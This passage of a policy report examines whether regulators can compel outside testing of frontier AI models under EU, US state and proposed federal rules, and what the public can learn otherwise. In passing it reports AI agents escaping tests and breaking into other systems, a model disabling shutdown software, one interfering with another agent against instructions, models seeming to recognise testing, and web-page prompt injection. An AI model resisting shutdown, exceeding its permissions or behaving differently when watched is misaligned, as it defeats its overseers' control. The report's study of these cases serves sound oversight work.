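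The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When choosing them, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

Fines for denying access can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate.

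*Article 93* lets the European Commission demand measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. The Commission can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the article doesn't make this conditional on an evaluation. A developer that blocks an evaluation could therefore keep the Commission from gathering the evidence it needs to demand risk reduction, but this would not necessarily keep the model on the market.

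These procedures may be too slow to help with any one model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so a fine for withholding a model could easily come after most customers had switched to a newer one. The fine would mainly discourage later refusals. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, but it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

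### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked the largest companies in these requests how they used external experts to test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies replied, and the AI Office was still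 analysing their answers in November.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

There is no public sign that the Commission has yet demanded access to a model. In December a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report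 by the German technology site Heise.

It is unclear whether the Commission could demand access to a model before its release, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts the escaped agents beyond the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's power to test would apply mostly after release.

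### The code of practice and external evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave, but the Act's preamble accepts internal or external testing. Virkkunen told journalists that the Act obliges developers to use external experts to test a very capable model, which is more definite than the Act's wording. The explicit duty to bring in outsiders comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

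Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter, a company must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- **A comparably safe model.** The company can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if the model is at least about as safe as one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify.
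- **No suitable evaluator.** The company can go ahead without one if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A company that relies on either exception must justify that choice in its model report to the AI Office, so the Office can learn why an external evaluation is missing even when the public can't.

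The exception for a failed search depends on who counts as qualified. The Code gives examples, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. The AI Office was still developing fuller requirements in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject. Until the office settles those requirements, a company has some room to decide that no candidate is qualified.

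Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators are owed adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and chain of thought. They should also get information such as the system prompt and earlier test results, along with enough computing power and engineering help. The company can take security risks into account when it arranges this.

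The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. OpenAI gave SecureBio four business days with Astra before release, which is hard to reconcile with that figure but doesn't prove a breach. The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators for the biological risks.

Under the Code, companies also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. An evaluator testing Claude Fable 5 for bioweapons risk under Appendix 3.5 could therefore refuse Anthropic's 30-day retention period. ARC Prize probably couldn't have used this rule, because its puzzles measure reasoning rather than a systemic risk, and it was not testing Fable 5 to help Anthropic comply with the Code.

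The Code is not legally binding, even on companies that sign it, so the Commission could not fine a signatory just for skipping external evaluation without a valid exception. But the company would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine under the Act.

Companies that haven't signed the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta, which rejected the Code, could argue that its internal tests are enough, and the Commission would have to judge whether they are. xAI has less room for that argument because it signed the chapter with the rules on external evaluators. The Commission can question both companies, test their models and fine them.

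### State laws on reporting

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far third-party evaluators were involved.

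A developer can meet that duty by truthfully reporting that no outsiders were involved. The law therefore reveals some refusals but doesn't forbid them. But the report doesn't have to list evaluators who were refused access, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the developer refused access or no one asked for it.

SB 53 can still give a promise of outside testing some legal force. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised to have outsiders test every new model could be penalised for releasing one without such a test. The risk would be much lower for a company that promised only to "consider" outside testing, so the law may also encourage vague promises.

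New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles California's law. Both laws require developers to report on third-party evaluation without requiring them to allow it. Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The three proposals in Congress

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to let outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that could change this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

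Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would attach the clearest consequence to refusing an evaluation. A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, so one that refused presumably could not release it. The regulator would not have to prove an offence or wait for a court to uphold a fine. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does without such a law.

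The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company would find it harder to hide a problem from evaluators on site than from a tester who had to request each document. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the version she introduced with Jay Obernolte in July, the government would have licensed private, independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and could have suspended a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies training the most capable models would have had to submit to these assessments (Saxena, *11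 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that follow it would monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

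Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) reports that it has no legal weight. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply with the accord.

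The audit is also narrower than a test of the model. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* says the audit is meant to check whether a company's control and monitoring systems work as intended. An auditor could confirm that a filter was running properly without finding out whether the model behind it could design a virus. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord gives the group no way to penalize a company that misses the deadline.

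| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers report outside testing? | Must they allow it? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission asks | Yes, by the Commission or its experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions | None of its own |
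| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, publicly | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, publicly | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | An audit of company controls only | None |

### One refusal, three testers

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion has just released a model in Europe and the United States. The EU AI Office, the US government's testing centre (formerly CAISI) and a university group each ask for 20 business days with a version that has no filters. The developer offers each of them five days on the ordinary service, with the filters on and every prompt logged.

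If the AI Office had asked informally, the developer would not yet have broken the law. The Commission could then issue a formal decision that required access to the unfiltered version, set a deadline and ordered an end to the logging. The developer might reply that the test didn't need that much access, since the regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If it lost that argument and still refused, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million.

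The US testers would have no comparable power, because developers work with them under voluntary agreements and no federal statute requires a company to hand over an unfiltered model. The government could still press the developer in other ways, as it did with Anthropic in June. This pressure can be stronger than a fine, but it depends on the administration's priorities, and the developer has no set procedure for contesting it.

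The university group would have no right to test the model in the US or the EU. If the developer had signed the EU's Code, it would have to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model was comparably safe. But the developer would choose the evaluators by its own published criteria, so it could reject this group and accept others. The Code also bars signatories from retaliating against these evaluators for their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. This protection is similar to the legal safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024.

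If the Commission appointed the group to carry out an evaluation, the group could ask for the same unfiltered model, and the developer would risk the €600 million fine if it refused.

### Arguments over compulsory access

The main argument for requiring access by law is that a regulator can then test the model instead of having to interpret the developer's silence.

Compelling access would also help with what NPR called a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, because an expert appointed by the Commission would not need the developer's goodwill. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including reported test results.

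To address developers' worries about trade secrets, the EU's rules bind appointed experts to confidentiality and have the Commission check their security arrangements. Developers already accept similar protections from evaluators they choose, but under the EU's rules they can't refuse access because they distrust the experts.

Security is the more serious objection. Every place that holds a model's weights is another target for thieves, and even an experienced government tester can lose control of AI agents, as AISI did in 2026. The Commission's own test environments are still under construction. For now, it would be safer to examine the most dangerous models on the developer's servers. The regulation allows this because it lets the Commission request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model.

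Critics also doubt that the tests are good enough to justify making them mandatory. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Researchers who favour testing also acknowledge its limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

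These weaknesses are a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, and a law that did so could make matters worse. But they don't justify leaving testing to developers, whose own evaluations have the same problems and produce results that outsiders can't check.

A shortage of skilled testers is harder to solve. Before the new powers took effect, only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outsiders, but many of those with the most experience testing advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. The Commission has to consider these ties but doesn't have to exclude anyone because of them. If it were very strict about them, it might end up with independent experts who had never tested an advanced model.

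Developers can also avoid compulsory access by not offering a model in the EU. The AI Act covers models that companies offer there, so it probably would not have entitled the Commission to test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to US organisations. If the Commission used its powers aggressively, some developers might release their best models in Europe later or not at all. The Commission would also risk a dispute with Trump, who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million in July under a different law. The groups that wrote to the Commission before August thought being too cautious was the greater danger. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years".

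## What the public can know about a deployed model that outsiders did not test

Few laws require developers to open their models to outside testers, so many people use AI systems that no outsider has fully tested. They can still read the developer's own test results, try the product themselves and follow reports of incidents. Business customers can also check how the model behaves in their own systems.

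### How often developers publish safety results

If outsiders had no early access, the developer's own results are usually the only public test evidence at launch. They can cover versions of the model that nobody else can use. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to report, so readers have more reason to believe an admitted weakness than a good score.

Many models are released without a published safety result. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one available by launch, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

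A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific issue, such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. It could be a number or a substantive finding, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48. General claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe did not count. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but readers can't match that claim to a result for a particular release.

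SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to that model's other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would have a rate of 10%, even if almost all its customers used the largest. The 3.6% is therefore a share of releases, not of use. SemiAnalysis warned against turning the companies' rates into a safety ranking, because companies name and count their versions differently.

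It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, but cautioned that the companies could have tested those models privately. Some evidence points to testing that the public doesn't see. Companies that register AI products in China must prepare a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, has run since 2024 with help from an industry alliance.

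The review had no comparable figures for American developers, so it can't show how much less the Chinese companies publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer has released a leading text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

The public also cannot see some American tests, because CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable days before the company took both offline in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. A developer's own report can therefore include outsiders' findings, but only if the developer let them test the model.

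### Outside tests of AI agents

A safety test of a model may be a poor guide to the safety of an agent built on it. The agent also has tools, memory and permission to act, so a hostile instruction hidden on a web page could lead it to send an email or make a purchase.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It found documented third-party testing for three of them, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, and no information about outside testing for 23 others. The remaining four fit neither description, perhaps because the information was incomplete. For instance, an outside company had tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot gave no methods or results.

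The developers' own test results were almost as hard to find, with none published for 25 of the 30 agents. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Some of the 23 agents may therefore have had private tests, and their developers did not necessarily refuse testing. But the researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30. If the survey missed published tests, most companies did not use that opportunity to point them out.

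Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that can carry out tasks by itself, was among the most autonomous agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed. They found no safety evaluation by Perplexity and no documented third-party testing. Security researchers had nevertheless found several flaws in 2025, including one that let text on a malicious web page act as a command. Outsiders can find serious problems without a formal evaluation, but they are unlikely to cover every risk that one would.

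### Results with and without safeguards

When a developer publishes a result, readers need to know whether the safeguards were on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by defeating them or stealing the model, and testing with them shows whether they work.

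The researchers illustrated this with four models that are now long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often each model complied.

GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two equally risky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied less than 15% of the time but scored only 55% on knowledge, so an attacker would probably have gained less by defeating its safeguards than by defeating o1's. These scores are dated, but newer models can differ in the same two ways.

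If a developer refuses outside testing, ordinary users can still test a closed model, but only with its safeguards on. Asking harmless questions can partly substitute for testing without safeguards, but a model that knows the chemistry may not be able to guide someone through making a weapon.

Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to versions of models without safeguards. At a minimum, they want companies to disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. This would reveal less to competitors than a raw score, but readers couldn't tell whether a model scored just below the threshold or far below it.

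### Differences between the tested and the deployed model

Even a thorough test may not describe the system people use. For its safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded whether companies had run their final safety tests on the version they released, and some entries read "Not Mentioned".

A model can change while keeping its name. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of it. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this checkpoint solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Anyone relying on the first test would have underestimated the newer version. Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI considered its standard limit of 2.5 million tokens per task fairly low, and in some experiments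 it allowed up to 100 million. A customer who pays for more computing may get a more capable agent than the one in the published test.

Filters can make the deployed system look weaker than the tested model. Like the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a base model but have different safeguards, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a Turkish news report. Since Fable 5.1 is on general sale, outsiders can use it to learn something about Mythos 5.1. Their results will probably apply best to Mythos 5.1 on tasks that rarely trigger the filters, such as drafting a contract. Fable 5.1 is much less informative about hacking and dangerous biology, where government testers most want to know what Mythos 5.1 can do.

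Anthropic explained that testers had deliberately removed Mythos 5's safeguards and given it internet access in the AISI test where it took unauthorised actions. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's copy would do the same.

Changing the instructions can have just as large an effect. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, warned DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 that it was about to be shut down. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. A business that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions, so these figures may not apply to its product.

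Developers also adjust safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with the new classifier that lowered Fable 5's programming score. Such changes can be desirable. In June, Anthropic agreed to keep looking for and addressing security risks in its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. But every fix makes earlier test results a less reliable guide to the current system. A published result should therefore include the date, exact version, filter settings and instructions, so that readers can at least tell what has changed.

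### What ordinary users can test

Fangcun tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API, without funding, free computing or special access from the company, so its 34 evaluations examined the service that developers were buying. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several evaluations, including blackmail scenarios. But in one long task it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

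Results like these can establish that a fault exists, but they are much weaker evidence that one is absent. If an outsider runs 300 representative tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a million tasks would produce 10,000 failures. DeepSeek's model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on a single platform in the week after its release, so even very rare failures could happen often.

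Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. If it behaved better as a result, it could misbehave more often in normal use than the published rates suggest.

### What incident reports add

Incidents show what happens in conditions that testers didn't plan for. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents in their survey. These reports can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes show how much damage it did. But no one can calculate a failure rate from them without also knowing how many times the agent completed similar tasks without trouble.

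An agent with no reported incidents may be safe, or it may have few users and attract little attention from security researchers. The developer may also know of incidents it hasn't made public. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A report to the government helps the public only if officials publish it or act on it.

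The system involved in an incident isn't always the one available to the public. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test. The break-in is a good reason to ask whether OpenAI's public products could do the same, but readers can't answer that from an incident report unless it details the model's version and safeguards.

### What customers can inspect

Business customers can try a system on their own documents and software before they rely on it. A bank that wants to know whether an agent can handle its loan applications may learn more from a careful trial than from a published benchmark. But the trial is unlikely to uncover rare or hidden behaviour, and other people learn nothing from it unless the bank publishes the results.

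Customers also differ in how closely they can watch an agent at work. Ten of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed provided detailed records of their actions and made their reasoning visible. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached a usage limit. A company that built an agent with HubSpot's Breeze could restrict the agent's tools and require approval for its actions, but it couldn't inspect the behaviour of the underlying OpenAI model.

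Vendors often offer compliance certificates as reassurance. Standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 mainly concern how a company protects its systems and data. A certificate can help a customer decide whether to trust the vendor with medical records, but it is little help in predicting whether an agent will follow malicious instructions on a web page.

Large customers could require a review before they buy. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the US government to award contracts only to developers whose models pass a security review, CNA reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A developer could still refuse the review, but it would lose the government's business. Smaller customers rarely have that leverage.

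### A public record of a refusal

None of this evidence shows which tests a developer refused. A short public record could show this without revealing anything about how the model works. It would need to include who asked for access, which model version and level of access they requested, what the developer declined, the reason it gave, the date, and whether anyone later reversed the decision. It should also separate the developer's stated reason from reasons others have suggested.

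Claude Mythos 5.1 is one of the best-documented cases. Public evidence fills in most of the record, but some entries are incomplete.

| Field | Entry for Claude Mythos 5.1 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked | AISI, which has a standing arrangement with Anthropic. No dated request is public | Letter from AISI's director |
| Version | Claude Mythos 5.1. The exact pre-release checkpoint is unknown | ITPro |
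| Access sought | Testing before release. The level and length of access are unknown | ITPro |
| What Anthropic declined | Any access for AISI before launch | ITPro and the director's letter |
| Reason Anthropic gave | None in public. It told AISI that no organisation outside the US had access | Minval Politika and the director's letter |
| Reason others reported | A White House request. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed this | LBC, relaying the Telegraph |
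| Date | Before the launch on 1 September 2026. The exact day is unknown | ITPro |
| Later reversed? | The White House reportedly dropped its request by 11 October. No public confirmation that AISI then got Mythos 5.1 | LBC and the minister's statement of 12 October |

The last entry is easy to get wrong. Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but this doesn't establish that AISI now had Mythos 5.1 as well. The only example given was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

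AISI could probably fill in most of the missing entries from its own correspondence, and Anthropic could give its reason for refusing. Until one of them confirms that AISI has received the model, the record should list the White House's reversal but still mark Anthropic's refusal as open.
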